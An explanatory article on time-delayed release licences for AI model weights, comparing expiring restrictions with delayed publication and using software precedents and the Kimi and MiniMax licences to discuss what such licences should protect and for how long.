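# Time-delayed release licences for AI models

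## What a time-delayed licence is

A time-delayed release licence initially limits what other people may do with a work, then lifts those limits on a date or after an event that the developer announces in advance. Software companies have used such terms since the 1990s, usually to protect their income for a while without keeping the code closed permanently. A few AI developers now apply the same idea to their models.

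### Weights, licences and the word "open"

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer trains the model on many examples, which adjusts the weights until the model does what the developer wants. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through a web page or an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the model.

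According to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), publishing a model's weights lets anyone who has them run the model on their own machines without sharing data with its developer. They can also alter the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or merging it with other models, which takes far less skill and computing power than building one from scratch. The same techniques remove safeguards. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model or take it back, because anyone with a copy can pass it on.

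Under copyright law, the author of a program controls who may copy it from the moment it is written, and a licence gives others permission to use it in specified ways. Whitacre and Zee (2026), in *Fair Source Software in the AI age*, call this the standard model of software licensing. An open source licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, lets anyone use, study, change and share the work for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation, has maintained the definition of "open source" since 1998. A source-available licence also applies to published work but forbids some uses, so it falls outside that definition.

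The standard model may not fit weights at all. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation argues that a file of weights is "basically data" and contains nothing that copyright covers. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* about its definition of open source AI leave the question to future court cases, and the OSI deliberately uses "terms" for weights and "licenses" for code. If Dolan is right, developers would probably have to rely on contract to restrict the use of published weights. A contract binds the people who agreed to it, but may not bind someone who got the file from one of them.

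"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses it for any model whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence allows, so a model can be both open-weight and source-available. On 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers acknowledged that what "open-weight" and "open source" mean "remains contested" and proposed a shared vocabulary. According to the OSI's summary, the proposed label is "Weights Available" for models under proprietary licences and "Open Weights" for models under open source licences. A model would therefore move from "Weights Available" to "Open Weights" when its restrictions expired, even though the weights had not changed.

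A time-delayed licence that ends in Apache 2.0 normally frees only the weights, so the model would still not be open source AI in the OSI's sense, which also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the OSI asks for.

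### Expiring restrictions and delayed publication

Developers delay openness in two ways. With expiring restrictions, the developer publishes the weights on the first day under a licence that temporarily forbids certain uses. With delayed publication, the developer publishes the weights later, usually selling access to the model in the meantime. In both, the protected period runs from first release to the end of the restrictions.

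Suppose a hospital wants to run a model on patient records that it cannot send to an outside company. Under expiring restrictions, it can download the model immediately, and a licence that forbids only the sale of hosted access may hardly affect it. Under delayed publication, it has to wait. A cloud company that wants to sell hosted access to the model has to wait in both cases, although expiring restrictions let it download the model in the meantime.

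Expiring restrictions protect a market position, but only against people who obey the law or have something to lose in court. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a licence does not physically prevent misuse once the public can download the model. A licence may be enough to restrain a cloud company, which has to advertise what it sells, but it is close to useless against a criminal who runs the model in private.

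Delayed publication holds back only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models people getting round the delay by stealing the weights, distilling the model (training another on its outputs), buying access through intermediaries or using a comparable foreign release. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate λ, so the chance of having one by year *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). The baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for the wider population of defenders. After a two-year delay, the adversaries have an 85 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defenders about 75 per cent. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. With rates like these, a long delay could mostly hold back the people it was supposed to protect.

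The two arrangements also carry different risks for users and developers. Someone who has downloaded a model under expiring restrictions already has the file, and if the licence contains its own end date, the developer's bankruptcy or change of heart should not matter much. Someone waiting for delayed publication depends on the developer keeping its promise. For the developer, publishing on the first day is riskier, because it cannot recall the copies if it then discovers a dangerous capability, whereas a developer that still holds the weights can decide not to publish.

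A developer that delays publication also makes two promises, to release the weights and to release them under certain terms, and it can keep one without the other. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, the company had promised an open source licence. It instead used its own licence, which requires a business that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use.

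Some open source advocates object to the practice, or at least to calling it open source. In *Query on "delayed open source" licensing*, a thread on an OSI mailing list, Kuhn (2023) called it "primarily a proprietary software model" and regretted that the OSI would not criticise it outright. That description is fair for the protected period, because users do not have the freedoms that define open source until the restrictions end. A developer who uses the label before then is claiming credit early.

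### Scheduled, event-driven and conditional release

*Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024), a survey that the OSI published in January 2024, is the fullest account of the practice in software. It defines the practice as distributing or deploying software under a proprietary licence at first and then, "in a planned fashion", publishing the source code under an open source licence. Sentry, a software company with its own time-delayed licence, helped to fund the survey, but the researchers state that it had no influence on their conclusions. They sort the cases by what ends the restrictions.

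In unconditional scheduled relicensing, the developer sets a delay, such as four years from each release, and the licence changes when the delay ends, with no other conditions. Most current examples are of this type.

In event-driven relicensing, the developer opens the work when an expected event occurs, typically opening the previous version when a new proprietary one comes out. Schoen and colleagues found loose versions of this in the early history of the practice and much less of it today. It may suit AI better than most software because developers replace their models often and in clearly numbered generations.

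Conditional relicensing depends on something that may never happen. For example, a developer might plan to open the work once funding arrives or a suitable non-profit agrees to look after it. Schoen and colleagues consider this the weakest match for their definition, and add that such plans do not always end in a release. A promise to publish a model's weights once tests show that the model is safe would fall into this category.

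Real arrangements can combine a condition with a fixed delay. North Road, which makes a tool for converting map files, promised to open each component exactly six months after sponsors' pledges reached a set level.

Schoen and colleagues leave out unplanned releases because they wanted to study delay as a deliberate strategy. Netscape published the source code of its browser in 1998, and that code eventually became Firefox, but Netscape had announced no such plan when it distributed the browser as a proprietary product. Many video game companies have likewise opened the code of old games that no longer sell, generally without having committed themselves to a schedule. The same distinction is practical for AI models, because customers cannot choose a model, and competitors cannot decide to wait for it, on the basis of a release that nobody has announced. A company that opens a retired model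 without an earlier commitment has therefore not used a time-delayed licence, though the release is still useful.

### Pledges and self-executing texts

Schoen and colleagues also distinguish a public pledge to relicense from a licence whose own text contains the change. A pledge requires somebody to make a new release under the new terms, while a self-executing licence changes without further action. The Functional Source License (FSL), which Sentry wrote, is an example of the second kind. In the copy of version 1.0 at ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, the original conditions "automatically terminate" on the second anniversary of release and the Apache 2.0 licence replaces them.

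The difference between delayed publication and expiring restrictions matters more for AI models than for most software, because only expiring restrictions can end automatically. With delayed publication, however carefully the licence is written, someone at the company must still decide to put the weights online, perhaps years later and under different management. Expiring restrictions can also depend on a pledge, when the developer publishes the weights under a restrictive licence and merely announces an intention to replace it. Users then have the weights but can't be certain that the restrictions will end.

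### Staged release

Time-delayed licensing is easy to confuse with staged release, in which a developer widens access to a system in steps. NTIA says staged release is meant to allow time for safety research and for the risks of one step to become apparent before the next. The standard example is GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI published 264 days after announcing it.

Staged release controls who has access to a model, and it need not change anyone's legal rights. A developer could give a model to ten laboratories, then to a thousand researchers, then to the public, all under the same terms. With expiring restrictions, everyone has the weights from the start and only the permissions change. Delayed publication overlaps with staged release, since a hosted service followed by public weights is a release in two steps. Such a release is time-delayed in the strict sense when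 the developer fixes the second step in advance. In a cautious staged release, the developer decides on the next step only after seeing the results of the last one.

Neither approach guarantees that people can use what they receive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, meaning whether a developer makes a component available, from access, meaning whether people have the equipment and skill to use it. It calculates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, at an initial cost of $200,000 or more. Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. When the restrictions on a model of that size expire, the hosting companies they were meant to keep out may benefit most.

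### From software to AI models

In the late 1990s the developer of Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents, sold each new version commercially and released it under an open source licence about a year later. Around the same time the volunteers behind the KDE desktop secured guarantees of eventual openness for Qt, the commercial toolkit they depended on. In 2016 the database company MariaDB standardised the practice with the Business Source License (BSL), a source-available licence that turns into an open source one on a stated date. Other database companies adopted it, and in August 2023 HashiCorp moved Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud infrastructure, from an open source licence to the BSL, prompting some users to maintain a rival version. Sentry published the Functional Source License (FSL) that November and has since promoted "Fair Source" as a name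 for licences of this kind. AI companies have used these licences too. Arcee AI put Mergekit, its library for merging models, under the BSL to stop large competitors from hosting it, but later reversed the change. Arcee AI's *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots* explains that having to ask permission slowed adoption even when a user's plans were acceptable. Mergekit is ordinary software, but a few developers have also applied dated terms to model weights or promised to publish older models on a schedule.

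### The designer's questions

A developer writing such a licence should first decide what to protect, because that largely determines the form of the delay. Restrictions that expire can hold off a rival hosting company, but a dangerous capability calls for withholding the weights, if any delay will help at all. The developer should then decide how long the protection needs to last, which depends on how quickly the advantage or danger fades. The terms should be clear enough that users can tell without a lawyer whether a planned use is allowed. Finally, the licence needs a trigger, which is the date, event or decision that ends the protected period. Unless the trigger is a fixed date, the licence should also name who decides that it has occurred.

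## Deciding what the restriction should protect

The usual commercial reason for restricting published weights is to limit competition from hosting companies, which run a developer's model and sell access to it. These companies did not pay to train the model, so they can charge less than the developer. Some developers also want to stop rivals from training on their models, or to make large companies pay to use them. These aims call for different restrictions, and a delay helps with some more than others.

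### How a host undercuts the developer

Moonshot AI, for example, had to pay to train Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model it released before K3. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave a training cost of $4.6 million for an earlier model in the same family, Kimi K2 Thinking, and attributed the figure to a source who spoke to CNBC. *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) reports that the chief executive, Yang Zhilin, called this "not an official number" and said the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it is research and experiments. The total cost was therefore probably higher. Published training costs also depend on what they cover. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives about $294,000 for one late stage of training R1, a Chinese model that rattled investors in 2025.

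Moonshot then published the weights, and any company with suitable hardware could download and serve them. The licences of the earlier Kimi models required only very large products to display the model's name, so a host owed Moonshot no money. A host's main expense is computing, which SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* puts at $0.14 per million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on one type of Nvidia chip, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. Staff and idle machines would add to the cost.

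Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, compares eleven companies that sell access to K2.6. The cheapest are CoreWeave at $0.58 per million tokens, SiliconFlow at $0.59 and DeepInfra at $0.60. These are blended prices, which average the charges for different kinds of token. Moonshot's own blended price is $0.70, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* page, so CoreWeave charges about 17 per cent less for Moonshot's model than Moonshot does. Blended prices are comparable only if they are calculated the same way. For example, DeepInfra has advertised K2.6 at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.50 per million output tokens, which it blends into $1.44.

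As a rough estimate, suppose that Moonshot also pays $0.14 to serve a million tokens, and ignore differences in how the sources count them. At a price of $0.70 it keeps $0.56 per million, and would have to sell about 8.2 trillion tokens to recover $4.6 million. If it matches CoreWeave's price, it keeps $0.44 and would need to sell about 10.5 trillion. CoreWeave has no training cost to recover, so it can keep cutting its price almost to the cost of computing. With each cut, Moonshot has to sell more tokens, and they become harder to sell.

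The hosts are also useful to Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected points out that the company has limited computing power and had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. Some customers will not send sensitive data to a Chinese company, so they can use the model only on their own machines or through another host. Moonshot therefore has much more reason to want a share of the hosts' income than to want them gone.

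MiniMax, another Chinese developer, complained instead about quality. In a discussion on the page for its M2.7 model, Ryan Lee of the company wrote that some hosts served noticeably worse versions because they had compressed the model too far, set it up wrongly or quietly swapped it for another. Users then blamed MiniMax. Developers with this problem want control over quality, which they could have without charging anybody.

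### Training on the model and using it without paying

Other companies benefit from published weights in ways besides hosting them. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, which makes coding software, used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for what its chief technology officer called "lower-level work".

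A licence can restrict a company that fine-tunes the weights, because the company has to copy and alter them. Training on a model's outputs is much harder to police, because a rival may get them through an ordinary account with any host and the developer may never find out. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic and US officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so Moonshot would be in an awkward position if it objected to a rival doing the same. K3's licence doesn't ban training on K3's outputs. A time-delayed licence gives weak protection against this kind of training, because a rival that trains on the outputs during the protected period keeps the benefit in its own model, whatever happens to the licence afterwards.

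A company like DoorDash does not compete with Moonshot. If it runs Moonshot's model itself, Moonshot loses a possible customer but does not gain a competitor selling the same model. A developer that wants payment from such users will not get it by restricting hosting. The developer would have to reserve commercial use more broadly, which affects far more people.

### Reserving all commercial use or only competing use

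Schoen and colleagues found that software companies have been moving from the broad restriction to the narrow one. Traditional delayed licences reserved direct commercial revenue for the developer by requiring businesses to get permission for any commercial use. More recent ones often bar only products or services that compete with the developer's own. The BSL can do either. Its standard text forbids all use in production, meaning real work rather than testing, but many licensors add a permission for everything except competing services. ArcticDB, a database, allows any use except selling a service in which outsiders create their own tables.

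MiniMax took the broad approach with M2.7. Under the terms in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, any commercial use requires prior written authorisation and a notice reading "Built with MiniMax M2.7". Commercial use covers any use intended primarily for commercial advantage or payment, including products that rely on the model and fine-tuned versions deployed for a commercial purpose. The first person to ask about the licence on MiniMax's page wanted to know whether they needed permission to write a commercial application with the model's help. Lee replied that business use was "not necessarily paid", but that companies should get in touch. MiniMax later added a clause allowing free personal use, including running the model on one's own machine to write code and develop applications, but the clause does not settle whether someone may sell those applications.

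Other users worried about free software, and asked whether the many companies that run Linux would break MiniMax's terms if a volunteer used M2.7 to fix a bug in it. They may be reading the terms too broadly, since the volunteer's own purpose would not be commercial. But a volunteer project can't easily check, so its safest course is to avoid the model.

Kimi K3's licence, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, is much narrower. It lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, and requires the separate agreement only from large companies that provide "Model as a Service". This term means letting others run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. It excludes finished products with the model built into particular features, and services that merely pass requests to another host. A company also needs the agreement if its affiliate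 runs such a business, and the $20 million threshold counts the whole group's revenue over any twelve consecutive months. Internal use is exempt if outsiders get neither the model nor its outputs. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

Under these terms, DoorDash could use K3 internally without asking Moonshot. But a cloud company above the threshold would need Moonshot's agreement even to build K3 into a product unrelated to hosting, because the condition applies to the company and not just to its hosting service.

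Each choice has different drawbacks for users. When a developer reserves all commercial use, a small business has to ask permission before it can rely on the model, and may not know whether or when the developer will agree. When the developer bars only competitors, most businesses can start immediately, but a company near the boundary has to guess whether the developer would regard it as a competitor, and the developer may expand into its market later. Critics of HashiCorp's switch to the BSL raised this worry. A restriction on hosting may leave customers with fewer hosts and higher prices, even if they are free to use the model themselves.

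The narrow restriction is better for a developer whose problem is other companies hosting its model, because the broad one deters many users who would never have taken the developer's customers.

### Why Ghostscript dropped its delay

Ghostscript, the program that pioneered delayed release, later abandoned it. L. Peter Deutsch first published Ghostscript under the GNU General Public License (GPL), an open source licence with a condition called copyleft, which requires anyone who distributes a program built on GPL code to release that program's source code under the GPL too. Vendors of fax software lawfully kept their own code closed by shipping Ghostscript alongside their products and calling it as a separate program, which the GPL allows. According to Schoen and colleagues, who heard the story from the lawyer Lawrence Rosen, Deutsch saw this as serious free riding.

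Around 1998, Deutsch put new versions of Ghostscript under the Aladdin Free Public License, which made the source code available but did not permit commercial redistribution. A vendor that wanted to ship the newest version therefore had to buy a licence. Once a version was about a year old, Deutsch's company released it under the GPL, first as "GNU Ghostscript" and later as "GPL Ghostscript". Richard Stallman, the founder of the GNU free software project, accepted the compromise and used the older version. Deutsch said the exclusive period would help pay for further development.

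In 2006, after Deutsch had sold the business, its owners dropped the delay and began offering each version under the GPL and a paid proprietary licence at the same time. They later replaced the GPL with the stricter Affero General Public License (AGPL). They had found that their customers, mostly companies that built Ghostscript into their own products, were paying to avoid copyleft, so the delay hardly changed their reasons to pay. Deutsch told Rosen that the owners had probably found it "a bit of complexity that didn't affect their revenue from commercial licensing". They also kept some faster modules for paying customers, and earned substantial revenue from late licence payments by pursuing companies that broke the GPL.

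This account of their reasons is second-hand, and Deutsch said it was only what he believed. But the owners have kept the simultaneous arrangement ever since, which supports his account. Qt was the other early example of delayed release, and its owners now also publish it under copyleft and proprietary licences simultaneously.

A developer considering a delay should ask why its customers pay, because a delay earns money only from those who would not settle for an older version. Schoen and colleagues think delays suit fast-moving software best, and that their advantage weakens or disappears when a year-old version is good enough for the typical user.

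### Copyleft with paid exceptions

Ghostscript's later model is one alternative to a delay. The developer publishes under strong copyleft on the first day and sells exceptions to companies that do not want to open their own code. Everyone gets an open source licence immediately, without having to ask. Redis, a widely used database, returned from more restrictive terms to open source this way in May 2025, when it adopted the AGPL. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*, recorded that Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, had wanted the change.

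Several users urged MiniMax to do the same. One argued that the AGPL would address the company's worry about commercial hosting and was a tested licence written by experts. Schoen and colleagues also wonder why so many companies choose the BSL when the AGPL might meet their goals well enough.

The AGPL may require too little of companies that host model weights. It requires companies that run a public service on modified software to publish their modifications. A host that serves K2.6 exactly as Moonshot released it would have no modifications to publish. A host that has compressed the model would at most have to publish the compressed version, which would hardly hurt its business. Application makers would also have little need for an exception to the licence, because an application that sends requests to a model resembles the fax software that called Ghostscript as a separate program. If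 few companies need an exception, the developer will earn little from selling them. Copyleft also depends on copyright, which may not cover weights.

A delay adds little where copyleft already brings in money, as Ghostscript's owners discovered. But the two can be used in sequence. MariaDB's MaxScale, the first product under the BSL, changes to the GPL when its commercial restriction ends after four years.

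### Revenue thresholds

A developer can also restrict companies by size. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to sign a commercial agreement, which affects only a handful of the largest companies. Mistral set a much lower limit for Devstral 2, a coding model released in December 2025. Its licence gives no rights to anyone whose employer had global revenue above $20 million in the preceding month. The limit also covers modified versions, including those that other companies supply.

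After the complaints about M2.7, MiniMax moved to a threshold in the licence for its next model, M3. A company whose products earn $20 million a year or less can use M3 commercially after sending a single notice, while a company whose products earn more needs written authorisation. Both must display the model's name.

Revenue thresholds suit developers that want payment from large users. Small companies are exempt, and most companies know their own revenue, so it is easier to tell who needs permission than under a ban on "competing" uses. But thresholds apply whether or not a company competes with the developer. A large hospital group would need a separate deal to use Devstral 2, although it poses no threat to Mistral's business, while a hosting company below the limit could undercut the developer without one.

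The threshold in K3's licence works differently because it applies only to companies that already sell access to models. Interconnected calls $20 million "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models earns more. In practice, Moonshot has restricted all but the smallest hosts.

If the restriction on companies above a size threshold had an end date, a large company that could not use a model at release would know when it could. A growing company would know that crossing the threshold would not leave it dependent on the developer's consent indefinitely. The developer would give up its claim on large users of old models, but that claim may be worth very little by then.

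### Permanent hosting restrictions

K3's hosting clause has no end date, so Moonshot can keep charging for as long as anyone wants to host the model and does not have to predict when the model will lose its value.

Early prices suggest that the clause had some effect. K3 was expensive by Chinese standards, at $15 per million output tokens against $4.40 for the rival GLM-5.2, so hosts had room to undercut it. Yet when the weights came out on 27 July 2026, Willison found that most of the seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, charged exactly what Moonshot did. Artificial Analysis found Moonshot, Baseten and Databricks tied as the cheapest of seven, at a blended $2.31 per million tokens.

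However, the clause did not end price competition. A wider comparison of seventeen providers by Artificial Analysis lists Makora at $1.72, LithosAI at $1.85 and Together AI at $2.08. Makora's price is about a quarter below Moonshot's, a bigger discount than CoreWeave offers on K2.6. Some of these hosts may be paying Moonshot a share of their revenue, and some may be too small to need an agreement. A hosting clause of this kind seems to work better for collecting a share of hosts' revenue than for protecting the developer's price.

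Requiring hosts to sign a contract with the developer also creates a legal risk for them. Interconnected explains that an American company could previously download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the US government prohibit this, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. The government could block a contract with Moonshot much more easily. The Commerce Department can block some transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and if the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, paying it would clearly count as doing business with it.

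An end date would help here, since hosts would no longer need a contract with Moonshot once the restriction lapsed. It would also protect customers if Moonshot lost interest in an old model and stopped answering requests, which could happen quickly. Moonshot announced K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights on 4 November, and TechNode confirmed the release the next day in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Artificial Analysis now labels K3 "deprecated" and recommends the newer model, but a large host still needs Moonshot's agreement to serve K3.

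### Whether restrictions drive users away

Some people think that developers should drop these restrictions, because they bring in less than developers lose when users go elsewhere. A user on MiniMax's page liked M2.7 but expected to look for another model, since even a tiny amount of income might put their work outside the licence. On another of MiniMax's discussion pages, a commenter claimed that Google's Gemma 3 got far less attention than its quality deserved because of its licence, and that Google had chosen Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 for that reason. In April 2025 Willison similarly argued that Llama's licence was becoming a liability now that users had good alternatives. Arcee AI's experience with Mergekit also supports this view.

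Moonshot's own history supports them too. Its first Kimi model was closed, and Interconnected says that the response was so poor that the company decided to open the weights of later models. Its reputation in the United States grew as programmers found those models good and cheap.

Most of this evidence is weak. Complaints on a model's page come from people who cared enough to write, and we can't know how Gemma 3 would have done under another licence. K3's clause did not keep away the large hosts it targets. Artificial Analysis tracked eleven providers in late 2026, including Amazon Bedrock. MiniMax's decision to loosen its terms is stronger evidence, because the company had a commercial interest in keeping them. Users welcomed the M3 licence, and one asked MiniMax to apply it to M2.7 as well. Broad restrictions on ordinary businesses seem to drive users away, while a clause aimed at large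 hosts may have little effect on a strong model's adoption.

Supporters of restrictions reply that the realistic alternative may be no release at all. Lee wrote that people inside MiniMax had disagreed over whether to publish M2.7's weights, and that a backlash would make the next release harder to argue for. Open models are also hard to make money from. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* quotes Wei Shen of Counterpoint Research, who said that an open model is a powerful way to reach users but "not a complete business model". TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The price of free") describes Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax as turning open licences into a way of charging.

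A delay is a compromise between these positions, but it does little for the users who complained to MiniMax. The prospect of using M2.7 freely in two years will not persuade a business to choose it today, because better models will probably be available by then. The promise is more useful to a company that already depends on the model and wants to know that it can keep using it. A delay also would not solve MiniMax's problem with bad hosts, who could return when the restriction ended. Several users instead suggested a trademark rule under which anyone could host the model, but only hosts that met published standards, such as a minimum numerical precision and the full context length (the amount of text the model can handle at once), could call it MiniMax. This rule could apply from the first day alongside an open source licence and would never need to expire.

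## Choosing how long the restrictions last

After deciding what to protect, a developer must choose how long to protect it. Governments face a similar choice with patents, which give inventors exclusive rights for a fixed number of years. In 1969 the economist William Nordhaus analysed how long patents should last, and much of his reasoning applies to licences.

### The trade-off

Budish, Roin and Williams (2016) restate Nordhaus's argument in modern terms in *Patents and Research Investments*. A firm pursues an invention if it expects to earn more during the years of protection than the research costs. Longer protection raises expected earnings, so firms make some inventions they would not have made otherwise. But it also covers inventions that firms would have made anyway, and for those the public pays high prices for longer and gets nothing in return. At the best length, the gain from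 slightly longer protection equals the loss.

In their version of the model, a firm goes ahead if p × min(t, T) × π ≥ c, where p is the chance that the research succeeds, t is the length of protection, T is the number of years before the invention becomes obsolete, π is the yearly profit and c is the cost. Min(t, T) is the smaller of t and T, so protection is worth nothing once the invention is obsolete. If nobody wants a model after two years, a ten-year restriction earns the developer no more than a two-year one, and in both cases outsiders can never use the model freely while it is still worth using.

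Whether a restriction benefits the public depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have published the weights under Apache 2.0 anyway, the restriction only limits what the public can do with them. If it would have kept the weights private, the public gains even if the restriction lasts a long time. Both situations seem to occur. Moonshot let anyone host Kimi K2.6, so it evidently did not need a hosting restriction to publish that model, whereas people inside MiniMax disagreed over whether to publish M2.7 at all.

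A government that sets a patent term is supposed to weigh the public's loss, but a developer choosing how long its own restrictions last has little reason to do so, except where a long period drives users away. Developers will therefore probably choose longer periods than would be best for everyone else.

Evidence from patents can't settle how many years the restrictions should last. Budish and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on how much more research firms do when protection lasts longer. Studies of patent reforms in Japan and in dozens of other countries found no measurable increase in research by domestic firms. But these studies could miss an effect, because a change in one country's law may matter little to firms that sell worldwide. Budish and colleagues calculate from cancer drug trials that an extra year of protection raises research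 investment by 7 to 24 per cent, but the result depends on an assumption that they call "very strong".

### The periods software companies chose

Schoen and colleagues list the periods that sixteen well-known BSL projects chose:

| Period after release | Number of projects | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | ArcticDB |
| 3 years | 4 | CockroachDB, Sentry, Akka, Codecov |
| 4 years | 9 | MaxScale, Materialize, Couchbase, Memgraph, SurrealDB, ReadySet, Terraform, ArangoDB, evitaDB |
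| 5 years | 2 | DragonflyDB, ZeroTier |

Two of the projects, evitaDB and ZeroTier, count in calendar years, so their exact periods depend on the month of release. Version 1.1 of the BSL ends the restrictions on each release no later than its fourth anniversary, so the five-year projects may have to open their code sooner than they planned.

Thirteen of the sixteen chose three or four years. Some periods outside this group are shorter. Sentry cut its period from three years to two when it moved from the BSL to the FSL. Schoen and colleagues also found an 18-month delay for the code editor Onivim 2, and Ghostscript's delay was about a year.

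The survey does not explain why four years is so common. MariaDB chose four years for its own product, and most of the projects that later moved to the BSL were also databases, so some may have copied MariaDB.

Databases are a poor guide to how long restrictions on AI models should last. A company may keep the same database for a decade, and moving its data is slow and risky. A four-year-old version may still meet its needs. Customers can often switch AI models much more easily, by sending their requests to a different service and checking that the answers are still good enough.

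### How much revenue a period protects

If a model's monthly revenue halves every h months, the developer earns half of the model's lifetime revenue in the first h months, a quarter in the next h months, and so on. By month T, the developer has earned a share of 1 − 2^(−T/h).

| Protected period | Share earned if revenue halves every 6 months | Share earned if revenue halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
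| 6 months | 50% | 29% |
| 12 months | 75% | 50% |
| 24 months | 93.75% | 75% |
| 36 months | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| 48 months | 99.6% | 93.75% |

If revenue halves every six months, extending the restrictions from two years to four raises the share of total revenue they protect by less than 6 percentage points. If it halves every twelve months, the same extension adds almost 19 points. A developer can also choose the share it wants to protect and calculate the period from that. Protecting 90 per cent takes about 3.3 times as long as revenue takes to halve, which is 20 months if revenue halves every six months and 40 months if it halves every twelve.

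Now suppose that the value outsiders would get from using the model freely falls at the same rate. The share of that value left after month T is 2^(−T/h), the same as the share of revenue that the developer has not yet earned. When h is six, a two-year period leaves outsiders 6.25 per cent of the value and a four-year period leaves them 0.4 per cent. A period that protects nearly all the revenue therefore leaves outsiders almost none of the value. No length stands out as the best, because each extra month reduces outsiders' share of the value by as much as it raises the developer's share of the revenue.

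A delay is a much better compromise if the model's value to outsiders lasts longer than its revenue. Suppose revenue halves every six months but the value to outsiders halves only every 24 months. After one year, the developer has earned 75 per cent of its revenue, and outsiders can still get 71 per cent of the value. After two years the figures are 94 and 50 per cent, and after four years they are 99.6 and 25 per cent. Extending the delay from two years to four would earn the developer very little more and halve the value left for outsiders.

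### Uses that outlast the market

Models built into devices, for example, probably lose value slowly. A company that builds a model into a camera needs it to fit on the camera's chip and do one job well, and may sell the same camera for years after better models appear. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone, even without a signal.

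If a hospital or a medical device maker has tested and documented a model for a regulator, it may have to repeat much of that work to replace the model. It could reasonably prefer an old model that it understands.

Researchers also need old models to repeat earlier experiments exactly. With open weights they can keep a copy and run it indefinitely, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model that it hosts. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, and counted a paper only if its researchers had used the model to produce their results. Use typically rose after release, peaked and then fell. It peaked after about four years for models released in 2019, but after about one and a half years for models released in 2023.

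Trišović also measured each model's lifespan, the time its use stayed above half its peak. Lifespans were 23 per cent shorter for each later year of release, and whether a model was open made little difference. Papers appear months after the research they describe, so use probably peaked somewhat earlier than these figures suggest. Models may still stay in use longer in science than in commerce, but their scientific lifespans are shrinking too.

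A long period does such users little harm if the licence bars only competing hosts, but much more if the developer has reserved all commercial use or withheld the weights. The case for a short period is therefore stronger when the restrictions are broader.

### What the formula leaves out

Revenue normally takes time to start falling after a release, because customers need time to discover and test a model. If revenue stayed level for six months and then halved every six months, the developer would have earned about 70 per cent of its total revenue after one year and 93 per cent after two. If the halving began at release, the figures would be 75 and 94 per cent. A slow start therefore matters mainly when the restrictions are short.

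The decline may not be smooth either. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, modelled how many fine-tuned versions each open-weight model accumulated, using an equation for how scientific papers gain citations. The equation has separate parameters for how soon interest arrives and how long it lasts. It fitted most models well, but some had abrupt jumps in use. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, identified groups of early users who stayed with a model far longer than later users did. A developer with many such users could see its revenue drop quickly and then level off, which would make the later years more valuable than the formula suggests.

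The formula also treats all revenue after the protected period as lost. But a developer can keep selling access alongside other hosts, as Moonshot does with K2.6, so it should lose only part of its remaining revenue when the restrictions expire. Money tends to be worth more to a developer now than in three years, especially if it has to pay for the next model. Both points favour a shorter period.

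Once the restrictions on an old model expire, it can also reduce sales of the developer's newer ones. If a two-year-old model is free and still good enough, some customers will not pay for the latest version. This favours a longer period, at least for developers whose new models are only slightly better than their old ones.

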